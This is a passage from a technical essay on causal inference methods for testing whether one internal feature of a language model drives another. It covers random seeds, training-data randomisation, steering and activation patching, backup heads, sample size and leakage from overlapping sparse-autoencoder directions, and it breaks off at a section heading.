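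Studying how a model develops requires experiments on training itself. Biderman and colleagues describe one such experiment. Researchers had noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. The researchers changed when the representation appeared during training and confirmed that it contributed to the later improvement.

The source of variation also matters for claims about other models. An effect of $A$ on $B$ in one model may depend on chance events in that model's training, and randomly editing more prompts in the same model won't show whether it does.

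### Random training seeds

Training the same kind of model with different seeds seems a natural way to randomise how a feature forms. A seed is the number that initialises a random number generator, which usually sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Seeds satisfy the independence assumption because the experimenter can choose them arbitrarily.

A seed is a poor instrument for $A$ because it can change every weight in the network, including the weights that compute $B$ from everything other than $A$, so the exclusion assumption fails. Seeds also have no natural order, so a higher seed number doesn't mean a larger dose of anything. If each seed is a separate instrument and produces one model, the seeds perfectly predict each model's average value of $A$. The instrumental estimate is then the ordinary regression slope of $B$ on $A$ across models, and choosing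 the seeds at random has removed none of the confounding.

Varying only one part of the seed doesn't isolate a small change either. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Each figure comes from only five models, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation.

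A correlation across training runs can even suggest the wrong sign for an effect within one model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules. The first required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also required the brackets to be properly nested. The string "))((" passes only the first. For each of 18 combinations of model size and training settings, they trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders.

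Models with attention heads that tracked whether brackets were properly nested usually applied the nesting rule to new strings on which the two rules gave different answers. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. Having such a head still predicted the rule across models, perhaps because whatever led a model to learn the rule also produced the head.

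Averages over seeds can also hide differences between groups of models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models trained with the same method can fall into two groups, one that performs well on a task and one that performs poorly. If $A$ strongly affects $B$ in half the models and has no effect in the rest, the average effect does not match the effect in any model.

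Seeds are more useful for testing whether a result generalises. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In all of them, attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott argues that claims about a mechanism can generalise in some respects, such as what it does and when it develops, but not in others, such as its position in the network. A researcher could likewise repeat an activation experiment on $A$ and $B$ in models trained with different seeds. The edits would identify the effect within each model, and comparing the models would show how much the effect varies.

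### Matching features across seeds

Repeating the experiment requires finding $A$ and $B$ again in every model, but few individual neurons have a clear counterpart. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating such neurons significantly increases the model's prediction error, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

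Directions are hard to match across models because two models can perform the same computation in different coordinates. If one model's activations are a rotated version of another's, and its weights are rotated to match, the two can produce identical outputs even though the same direction represents something different in each. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their average. After a single rotation, calculated from one batch of activations, the SAE worked almost as well on the second model as one trained on that model.

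McCann also trained a separate SAE for each model and found that 98% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means an identical direction), and the best matches averaged above 0.9. This is puzzling if the models differ by a random rotation, because the closest of 16,000 random directions to a given feature in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from similar weights and stayed somewhat similar. Whatever the reason, the match between directions poorly predicted whether an SAE would work on another model.

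Features can differ even when only the SAE's seed changes and the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The shared fraction depends on dictionary size, falling from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768 in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). It also depends on how a match is defined. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) required two features to be each other's closest match and have a similarity of at least 0.7, and under 4% qualified.

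In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features often tracked punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every SAE, so the SAEs seem to have divided up the same information differently.

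Features with similar directions may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether ablating each feature in a matched pair changes the model's output in the same way. In an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test increased from layer 6 to layer 11.

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of four language models into a shared space, then trains a single SAE there. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 most active features were the same. A shared dictionary makes it easier to identify $A$ in each model, but the seed is still not a valid instrument because it also changes everything else.

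### Random inclusion of training data

Choosing training data at random allows a more specific intervention than changing the seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on random halves of a dataset. In one, researchers divided the text into 4,656 chunks and repeatedly trained GPT-2 further on a different random half of them. Comparing the resulting models shows how including particular chunks affects the model's behaviour.

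Seeds add noise to these experiments, so the researchers trained several models on each half. For GPT-2, they used the same set of seeds for every half. If a seed raises a measurement by the same amount whichever half the model is trained on, that shift cancels out when they compare the halves. Any effect of the seed that depends on the data remains.

Training data can still violate the exclusion restriction when used as an instrument for $A$. Adding documents about Paris may strengthen a Paris feature, but it can also directly change the weights that compute a France feature. Training data may also be a weak instrument, since one document among millions usually has little influence. Each new observation requires another training run.

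Researchers can reduce the computation needed by repeating only part of training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved version of a model, change selected documents in the next batch of training data, and compare the result with the original model. For example, to test whether a model learns a fact because two names appear together, they can remove "Paris" from documents that also mention "France". Their experiments support a link between such co-occurrences and what models learn, but existing methods for finding the relevant documents didn't fully explain the models' knowledge or biases. Because the researchers choose the changes, the comparison doesn't use the randomness of the data.

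Another way to get more observations is to randomise several things within one training run. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) uses physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying when conditions change. For each of 17 problem types, the researchers randomly chose whether to include zero, one, two or four worked examples in the training data, then repeated the assignment with a second seed. This gave 34 observations, one for each problem type in each run. Researchers could use the same design to randomise how much text a model sees about each of many concepts, then measure the corresponding features. The observations would not be fully independent, because examples of one type may also help the model with another.

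Researchers also have to specify in their question which part of training stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues point out that data seen later in training tends to have more influence. A document's average effect across retraining runs with shuffled data can therefore differ from its effect in the run that produced a given model.

Training data could in principle serve as an instrument for questions about development, such as whether learning $A$ helps a model learn $B$. An experimenter would randomly vary the number of documents that teach $A$ and measure both features in each finished model. The ratio estimate would be valid only if those documents taught the model nothing about $B$ except through $A$. Texts about Paris would violate this condition if $B$ is a feature for France, because many of them mention France directly.

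## Running the test on two features

A randomised test of whether $A$ drives $B$ compares the values of $B$ with and without a random change to $A$. The comparison takes a few lines of code, but what the result means depends on the other choices made in running the test. It is sensible to work through seven steps in this order.

1. List the causal graphs that are still possible. If $A$ is in layer 10 and $B$ is in layer 15 of the same forward pass, both depend on the prompt, and the open question is whether $A$ also affects $B$.
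2. Sample prompts from a stated population, without looking at $A$ or $B$ first.
3. Assign the edits at random. For steering, flip a coin for each prompt. For an interchange intervention, draw a random donor prompt.
4. Read $A$ again after the edit to confirm that it moved.
5. Measure $B$ with and without the edit.
6. Where the wiring permits, edit $B$ and measure $A$.
7. Report the average effect and its uncertainty, along with the prompts and edits it covers.

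In step 3, flipping a coin for each prompt works as well as editing a random half of them. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) notes that both designs make the assignment independent of how each unit would respond. The size of the edit needs more thought, because steering a feature by more than its highest observed value may test how the network handles values it never normally computes. Guo and colleagues found that when they steered by up to that value, the gradient still predicted the sign of the effect for nearly every feature.

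Step 4 guards against a false null result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small test model in which a learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the feature did have an effect.

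Step 5 is more complicated for SAEs that use a TopK rule. These SAEs score every feature, keep the $k$ highest positive scores as feature values and set the other values to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and the three highest scores are 1.2 for $C$, 1.0 for $D$ and 0.95 for $B$, so $B$'s value is zero. If an edit to $A$ lowers $D$'s score to 0.9, $B$ enters the top two and its value jumps from 0 to 0.95, although its score has not changed. An edit could also cause the opposite error by raising $B$'s score from 0.3 to 0.8 while leaving its value at zero.

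Such jumps are common. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) removed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. The set of active features in the second layer changed in 74–89% of cases. Features that entered or left this set accounted for most of the total change, and their values typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their scores. In a pair of SAEs without the TopK rule, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

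The jumps seem to come partly from the dictionary rather than the model. Li predicted the new feature values with and without the jumps, and wrote each set back into the small model Pythia-70M. The predictions with jumps matched the SAE's new values much better, but were worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. A researcher should therefore record $B$'s score as well as its value, and be suspicious of an effect that appears only in the value.

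### The test on the toy network

In the toy network, $A = s + 0.5t$ and $B = 2s + gA$, and ordinary prompts give a slope of $1.6 + g$ instead of the true effect, $g$. Now replace $A$ on each prompt with its value $A'$ on a randomly chosen donor prompt. The network computes $B = 2s + gA'$. Since the donor has nothing to do with the current prompt, $A'$ is independent of $s$, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(A',B)}{\mathrm{var}(A')} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A',s) + g\,\mathrm{var}(A')}{\mathrm{var}(A')} = g.$$

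The table gives the average of $B$ for each donor value under three versions of the network. The last is the threshold rule, in which $B$ is 2 when $A$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Donor value of A | Average B if g = 0 | Average B if g = −1 | Average B under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Slope with random donors | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
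| Slope on ordinary prompts | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Random donors immediately separate the network with $g = 0$ from the threshold rule. With $g = -1$, the test also corrects the sign.

The donors have to be unrelated to the current prompt. Suppose a researcher tries to keep the edits natural by choosing donors on the same topic, so that each donor has the same $s$ as the prompt. Then $A' = s + 0.5t'$, where $t'$ comes from the donor, and the slope goes back to $1.6 + g$. Comparing each prompt with its own unedited run avoids this, because $s$ is the same in both runs and $B$ changes by exactly $g(A' - A)$.

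With steering, we instead add 0.4 to $A$ when a coin flip comes up heads. The flip is independent of $s$ and $t$, so $B$ is $0.4g$ higher on average after heads than after tails. Dividing this difference by 0.4 gives $g$ again.

The analysis has to compare heads with tails rather than regress $B$ on the steered value of $A$. Steering is a soft intervention, so the steered $A$ still rises and falls with $s$. In the toy network, the coin flip raises the variance of $A$ only from 0.3125 to 0.3525. Regressing $B$ on the steered $A$ therefore gives $0.5/0.3525 + g$, or about $1.42 + g$, which is hardly better than the slope on ordinary prompts.

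Dividing $0.4g$ by 0.4 only converts the result into an effect per unit of $A$, although it resembles the ratio estimate from Mendelian randomisation. Epidemiologists need that ratio because they can't set anyone's cholesterol and have to estimate how far a variant moves it. An experimenter who controls $A$ directly already knows how far it moved, so comparing $B$ with and without the edit is an ordinary randomised experiment and doesn't need the instrument formula.

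### When the edit moves A imperfectly

The formula becomes useful again when the experimenter can't control $A$ exactly. They may be editing an earlier layer, or one of many neurons that feed into $A$. Even an edit along $A$'s own direction can change the SAE's measurement of $A$ by an unexpected amount, because the SAE's encoder and decoder use different weights for the same feature.

Suppose the experimenter tries to add 0.4 to $A$, but the edit works only on prompts that are questions ($t = 1$). On average $A$ rises by 0.2 and $B$ rises by $0.2g$. Dividing the rise in $B$ by the measured 0.2 gives the correct value, $g$, whereas dividing by the intended 0.4 gives $g/2$. The coin flip is now an instrument in the full sense, because the experimenter has to estimate how much it changes $A$.

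The ratio then describes only the prompts on which the edit changed $A$. If the effect of $A$ on $B$ is 1 for questions and 3 for other prompts, the average effect is 2, but the ratio is 1. The estimate is also unstable when the edit barely changes $A$, because a small error in the denominator causes a large error in the result. It also relies on exclusion, which is harder to defend for an edit several layers earlier than for one made at $A$ itself.

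### What each pattern of results leaves open

Testing in both directions has four possible outcomes. The table lists the causal graphs consistent with each, assuming that each edit directly changes only its target, the tests detect every real effect, and effects are roughly linear.

| B responds to edits of A | A responds to edits of B | Graphs left if A and B correlate on ordinary prompts | Graphs left if they don't correlate |
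|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A → B, with or without a common cause | A → B, and a common cause that offsets it |
| No | Yes | B → A, with or without a common cause | B → A, and a common cause that offsets it |
| Yes | Yes | Each drives the other at different tokens, with or without a common cause | The same, with influences that offset each other |
| No | No | A common cause, or an effect of how the prompts were chosen | No connection |

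The toy network with $g = -1.6$ is an example of the upper right-hand cell.

If $A$ comes before $B$ in a single forward pass, editing $B$ cannot change $A$, so the only possible outcomes are those in which $A$ does not respond. Editing $B$ is still worth a few minutes as a check on the code. If $A$ changes, the program has probably edited the wrong layer or token.

The third row requires text generation, where $B$ at one token can influence $A$ at the next. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses a suitable design with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. At each eligible step, a coin flip determines whether to intervene, for example by reviewing a command before the agent runs it. Earlier interventions can affect all later steps, but each new coin flip is still random given the history. A researcher could similarly flip a coin at every generated token to decide whether to steer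 $B$, then measure $A$ at the next token. A single long answer would supply hundreds of random assignments, although they would be less informative than the same number of separate prompts.

Steering can also reveal whether $A$ and $B$ share a common cause in addition to the link $A \to B$. If $A$ drives $B$ and nothing influences both, steering $A$ changes the distribution of $B$ but not how $B$ depends on $A$, so the regression slope stays the same. In the toy network, the slope falls from $1.6 + g$ to $1.42 + g$ because $s$ influences both features.

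### How the choice of prompts can mislead

Researchers often test a feature only on prompts where it is active, since ablating an inactive feature does nothing. The coin flip is still just as random within this group, but selecting prompts this way can create correlations between unconnected features, which make the results easy to misread.

In the toy network, $A$ is zero only when $s$ and $t$ are both 0. Let $C = t$ be a third feature, which marks questions, and let $g = 0$, so that $B = 2s$. Over all prompts, $B$ and $C$ are independent. Keeping only the prompts where $A$ is active removes the combination $s = t = 0$, and $B$ and $C$ correlate at −0.5 across the other three combinations. This is the collider effect from the refusal feature example. If a researcher then edits $C$ and finds that $B$ does not change, "$B$ drives $C$" seems to explain the correlation.

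*When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong et al., 2025) shows that standard methods for learning causal graphs make this mistake. In its example, blood glucose and hearing ability are unrelated in the general population, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and a trial enrols only Alzheimer's patients. If both variables range evenly from 1 to 2 and the trial accepts only people whose total is at least 3, then hearing ranges from 1.75 to 2 among patients with a glucose level of 1.25.

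Now a treatment lowers glucose by 0.5 in a random group of patients. Treated patients whose glucose is now 1.25 started at 1.75, so their hearing ranges from 1.25 to 2. The treatment did not change anyone's hearing, but it changed the relationship between hearing and glucose. We would expect this combination if hearing affected glucose, and a standard algorithm would report an arrow from hearing to glucose.

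Luo and colleagues prove that experiments on glucose alone cannot distinguish the false arrow, from hearing to glucose, from selection. Adding an experiment on hearing can, because changing hearing would change glucose if the arrow were real. For features in one forward pass, the model's wiring may already rule out the false arrow, but the correlation could still be mistaken for the effect of a hidden common cause. Sampling prompts without regard to the features avoids the problem.

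Selection can also create a false direct effect. In another of their examples, shrubs affect pests only by attracting birds that eat the pests. An ecologist studies only fields with many pests and plants more shrubs in them. Afterwards, shrubs and pests are associated even among fields with the same number of birds, so the shrubs seem to repel pests directly. This happens because selecting fields with many pests linked the natural number of shrubs in each field to whatever else affects its pests. A researcher who tests whether $A$ affects $B$ only through some feature $M$ could make the same error by choosing prompts on which $B$ is high.

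Luo and colleagues stress that the timing of selection matters, and filtering prompts after the edit is worse than filtering them before. Suppose $A$ has no effect on $B$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the researcher keeps only the prompts that the model refuses after the edit. If the model refuses exactly when $B = 1$ or the researcher has steered $A$, all the steered prompts remain, with an average $B$ of 0.5, but the only unsteered prompts that remain are those with $B = 1$. Steering therefore appears to lower $B$ by 0.5. Dropping prompts where the edit made the output incoherent carries the same risk.

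Even with a fair sample, an average effect can hide a lot of variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute coherently to a model's output without pushing it in the same direction in every context. Reporting the effect separately for a few types of prompt, chosen in advance, can reveal such variation and requires nothing extra.

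### Swapping values in the two directions

Many interpretability experiments use pairs of prompts, a clean one that produces some behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. A researcher can run the clean prompt and insert $A$'s corrupted value (noising), or run the corrupted prompt and insert $A$'s clean value (denoising). The two methods do not necessarily measure the same effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they measure different quantities. Write $B(\text{clean}, A_{\text{corr}})$ for the value of $B$ on the clean prompt with $A$'s corrupted value inserted, and so on. Then

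$$\text{noising effect} = B(\text{clean}, A_{\text{clean}}) - B(\text{clean}, A_{\text{corr}}),$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = B(\text{corr}, A_{\text{clean}}) - B(\text{corr}, A_{\text{corr}}).$$

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction,

$$\text{INT} = B(\text{clean}, A_{\text{clean}}) - B(\text{corr}, A_{\text{clean}}) - B(\text{clean}, A_{\text{corr}}) + B(\text{corr}, A_{\text{corr}}).$$

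The interaction measures how much $A$'s effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the model's output as the outcome, but the formula also applies when the outcome is a later feature. Three simple rules show how large the difference can be. In each, $A$ and another quantity $s$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule for B | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
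|---|---|---|---|
| B = s + A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B = 1 only if s and A are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 1 if either s or A is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Restoring $A$ alone has no effect on $B$ when $B$ needs both inputs, and removing $A$ alone has no effect when either input is enough. A researcher who runs only one kind of swap will therefore miss one of these edges.

The interaction is zero if everything after $A$ is linear, as in the toy network. More generally, its size is at most the product of how much $A$ differs between the two prompts, how much the information that bypasses $A$ differs, and how sharply the rest of the network curves. Noising and denoising therefore give similar results when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking all the attention heads in a model by their noising effects and then by their denoising effects. The table gives some of the correlations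 between the two rankings.

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a singular or plural verb | GPT-2 small | One word changes number | 0.996 |
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Complete a range of years | GPT-2 small | A larger change | 0.513 |
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |
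| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 medium | New names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Complete a range of years | GPT-2 XL | A larger change | 0.10 |

At 0.10, a head's importance in one direction barely predicts its importance in the other. Tests on artificial benchmarks can miss the problem. Of 129 small transformers that researchers compiled from known programs, 99 had almost no interaction anywhere.

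Random donors average over these cases. If we add an interaction to the toy network, so that $B = 2s + 0.5A + sA$, raising $A$ by 1 raises $B$ by 0.5 when $s = 0$ and by 1.5 when $s = 1$. With random donors the slope is 1, because half the prompts have $s = 1$. This average is correct, but it would differ in a sample with more mentions of France. Running all four combinations of prompt and value for each pair takes little compute and shows directly whether the effect depends on the prompt.

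### When a real edge shows no effect

The rule in which either input is enough has a well-known counterpart in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. This preference is a difference between logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Other heads, known as backup name movers, compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

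A backup can be as hard to detect as the part it protects. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. Their method ranks heads by how much their ablation effects grow after the name movers are removed. It separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

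Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in some of the backups but not all. The noising effect of one head, L10H2 (layer 10, head 2), grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the name movers. Another, L11H2, went from harming the task to helping it. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. The pattern also appears outside GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes how the response of backup heads in Pythia-410M grew as ten heads that retrieve information were removed one at a time.

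A backup feature can hide an edge in the same way. Suppose $B = A + C$, where $C$ is a backup that equals $1 - A$ when $A$ is below 1 and zero otherwise. On ordinary prompts $A$ is 1, so $C$ is inactive. Ablating $A$ activates $C$ and $B$ stays at 1, so the total effect on $B$ is zero even though $A$ feeds directly into it. To find the edge, the researcher can hold $C$ at zero while ablating $A$, which makes $B$ fall to 0.

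Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts oppose the main signal all along, so removing the signal removes that opposition rather than switching on a backup. In the example, such an opposing part might be $C = -0.6A$. The two accounts make different predictions about how the response changes with the size of the edit.

| | A = 0 | A = 0.5 | A = 1 (ordinary) | A = 1.4 |
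|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with a backup that switches on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B with a constant counterweight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on four chat models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The team moved these neurons in stages from their ordinary values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Straight lines fitted to three stages predicted the stages in between fairly well. The responses levelled off beyond the fully swapped value.

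This is good evidence for counterweights, but it comes from components the team selected because their weights link them to words for truth and falsehood. It also need not conflict with the earlier results. If a component has a steady contribution of 0.3 and a counterweight of −0.3, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the main signal is gone. In an experiment with only those two conditions, it would look like a dormant backup.

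A test of $A$ on $B$ should therefore use edits of several sizes, both up and down. In the example, steering $A$ upwards reveals the edge with either kind of compensation, while ablation reveals it only with the counterweight. If every edit gives a null result, the researcher can repeat the test while holding the most likely backups fixed. Without that step, the null result shows only that this kind of edit has no detectable total effect on $B$.

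### How many prompts the test needs

Single features often have small effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one particular word. They ablated such features in 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, and in 178 of them the word's logit fell significantly more than when they ablated comparable features. In Gemma 2 2B, the average change ranged from −0.006 in the earliest quarter of layers, with one type of SAE, to −0.262 in the last quarter, with another. These changes cut the odds of the word by 0.6% and about 23% respectively.

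The type of SAE also mattered. With the type that Cho and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B and a related model, a word's rank among the model's predictions, read off at the edited layer, stayed close to its original value for 96–98% of features. The figure was 62–71% for most other combinations of model and SAE. A null result with one SAE may therefore not hold for another.

Effects on later features may be easier to detect than effects on the output. In the same experiments, ablating early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as ablating late ones, even though it changed the output less.

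Detecting a small effect takes many prompts. Suppose the change in $B$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. Detecting an average change of 0.006 with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, then takes about 2,200 prompts. An average change of 0.26 would be obvious from a handful. These figures assume that each edited run is compared with the unedited run on the same prompt, which removes variation between prompts that is unrelated to the edit.

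Researchers tend to check their results as they come in and stop when the answer looks clear. This makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid, because each extra check is another opportunity to get a clear-looking result by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a type of interval that stays valid however often the researcher looks. The method needs scores with a known range, such as 0 to 1. On GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, an interval that adapts to the variation in the data needed 102 runs to confirm that the circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour. A simpler interval, which uses only the range and the number of runs, needed 1,875.

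Asiaee also recommends stating the distribution of edits, because the answer can depend on it as much as on the model. In one experiment, a reduced version of an image classifier kept 256 of a layer's 512 units. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value on another image, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

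Testing many pairs requires a stricter standard. Ten features in different layers have 45 possible edges, and at the 5% level about two would appear real by chance even if none were. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45, so that each edge needs a p-value below about 0.001. Méloux and colleagues propose running the whole procedure on many copies of the model with random weights, which shows how often an effect of the observed size arises in a network that has learned nothing.

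## Checking that the edit acts only through its target

Assigning edits at random ensures independence, and reading $A$ again after the edit checks relevance. Exclusion, the assumption that the edit reaches $B$ only through $A$, is most likely to fail inside a network. Neither randomisation nor a larger sample makes it more likely to hold, because it depends on what else the edit changes in the activations.

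### A leak in the toy network

Give the toy network a new feature $C$ in the same layer as $A$, unrelated to $s$ and $t$, so that $B = 2s + gA + C$. Let $g = 0$, so that $A$ has no effect on $B$. An experimenter adds 0.4 to $A$ along the direction that an SAE learned for it. That direction is slightly wrong and contains some of $C$'s, so the edit also raises $C$ by 0.12. $B$ rises by 0.12 as well, and the estimated effect of $A$ is

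$$\frac{0.12}{0.4} = 0.3.$$

The true effect, $g$, is zero here. For any other $g$, the estimate is $g + 0.3$. If $g = -0.1$, the estimate is 0.2, which has the wrong sign. If $g = -0.3$, the estimate is zero, so a real edge is missed.

This is the network's version of pleiotropy. In genetics, a direct path of a given size biases the estimate less when the variant moves $X$ a lot. Here the leak grows in proportion to the edit, so a larger edit doesn't reduce the bias. Adding 0.8 to $A$ moves $C$ by 0.24, so the estimate stays at 0.3.

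The example assumes that changing $A$ on ordinary prompts does not also change $C$. If the network itself stored $A$ along a direction that overlapped with $C$'s, ordinary changes in $A$ would also shift $B$. The 0.3 would then be a real, though accidental, effect of $A$. An edit leaks when it changes something that ordinary changes in $A$ do not.

### Overlapping directions

Superposition makes some overlap between features unavoidable. Suppose all directions have length 1 and a later layer reads each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. An edit of size $\delta$ along $f_j$ then changes the reading of another feature $k$ by $\delta\langle f_j, f_k\rangle$. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves that the spill-over into a model's output is limited by the sum of the squares of these changes. It also cites a bound by Welch, which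 implies that for $d$ features in $m$ dimensions the sum averages at least $\delta^2(d/m - 1)$.

For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this bound is about 27 times the square of the edit. The typical overlap between features can still be as low as 0.02, in which case an edit of 0.4 would change the reading of a typical other feature by only 0.008. But the bound applies to an average, and related features can overlap far more.

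Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by training SAEs with a penalty on it. They inserted each SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They then swapped features for 12 men's first names in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the model's answer in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none. Accuracy on the problems was about the same.

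The improvement is real but limited. A quarter of the swaps still failed, and by one measure, swaps changed the other active features more with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. Unchanged accuracy is also an easy test to pass, because the name in a word problem doesn't affect the arithmetic. The treatment also changes the model, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know about the original.

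### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction omits part of every activation. If the experimenter encodes an activation, changes one feature's value and decodes the result, the network continues without the omitted part. If that part contributes 0.2 to $B$ on some prompt, $B$ falls by 0.2 even when the experimenter leaves $A$ unchanged.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features in image models, avoids this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change due to the selected feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) computes the reconstruction error before the edit and restores it afterwards. Both methods are equivalent to the standard edit, $x' = x + (\tau - z_j)d_j$. A researcher can check somebody else's code for the mistake by running it with the feature's value unchanged, which should leave $B$ unchanged too.

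Restoring the error does not ensure that an edit along $A$'s direction changes only $A$. *Steering LLMs?* points out that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive. $A$'s direction may partly encode a quantity that has no feature of its own. The edit would then change that quantity too, and a search through the SAE's features afterwards could miss the change.

### Several features at once

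Some edits change many features because of how they are constructed. A common way to find a steering direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. The resulting direction includes every difference between the two sets. If one set is about Paris and its prompts are also longer and more formal, steering with that direction also changes the features for length and formality.

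Editing at many tokens has a similar effect, because the edit can reach $B$ from tokens where $A$ is normally inactive. *From Activation to Intervention* restricts each edit to the smallest set of image patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's activity, with a minimum of four patches.

Even editing one feature at one token can disturb many others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, relative to the change in the output. In GPT-2 small, features with close neighbours in the dictionary disturbed more later features (a rank correlation of 0.47), as we would expect if overlap were the cause. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was instead how strongly the feature's direction acts on the output logits.

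Such statistics can help researchers choose a cleaner edit before they run the test. Duan used them to rank features that played no part in fitting the predictions. In Llama, the features ranked cleanest disturbed 0.21 later features per unit of output change, compared with 0.28 for those ranked messiest.

However, these counts mix leaks with legitimate effects of $A$. If $A$ drives a feature $M$ in layer 12 and $M$ drives $B$, the change in $M$ is part of how $A$ affects $B$. Exclusion fails only if the edit changes something that does not depend on $A$. Leaks are easiest to identify in $A$'s own layer, because features in the same layer cannot influence one another.

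### Activations that never occur naturally

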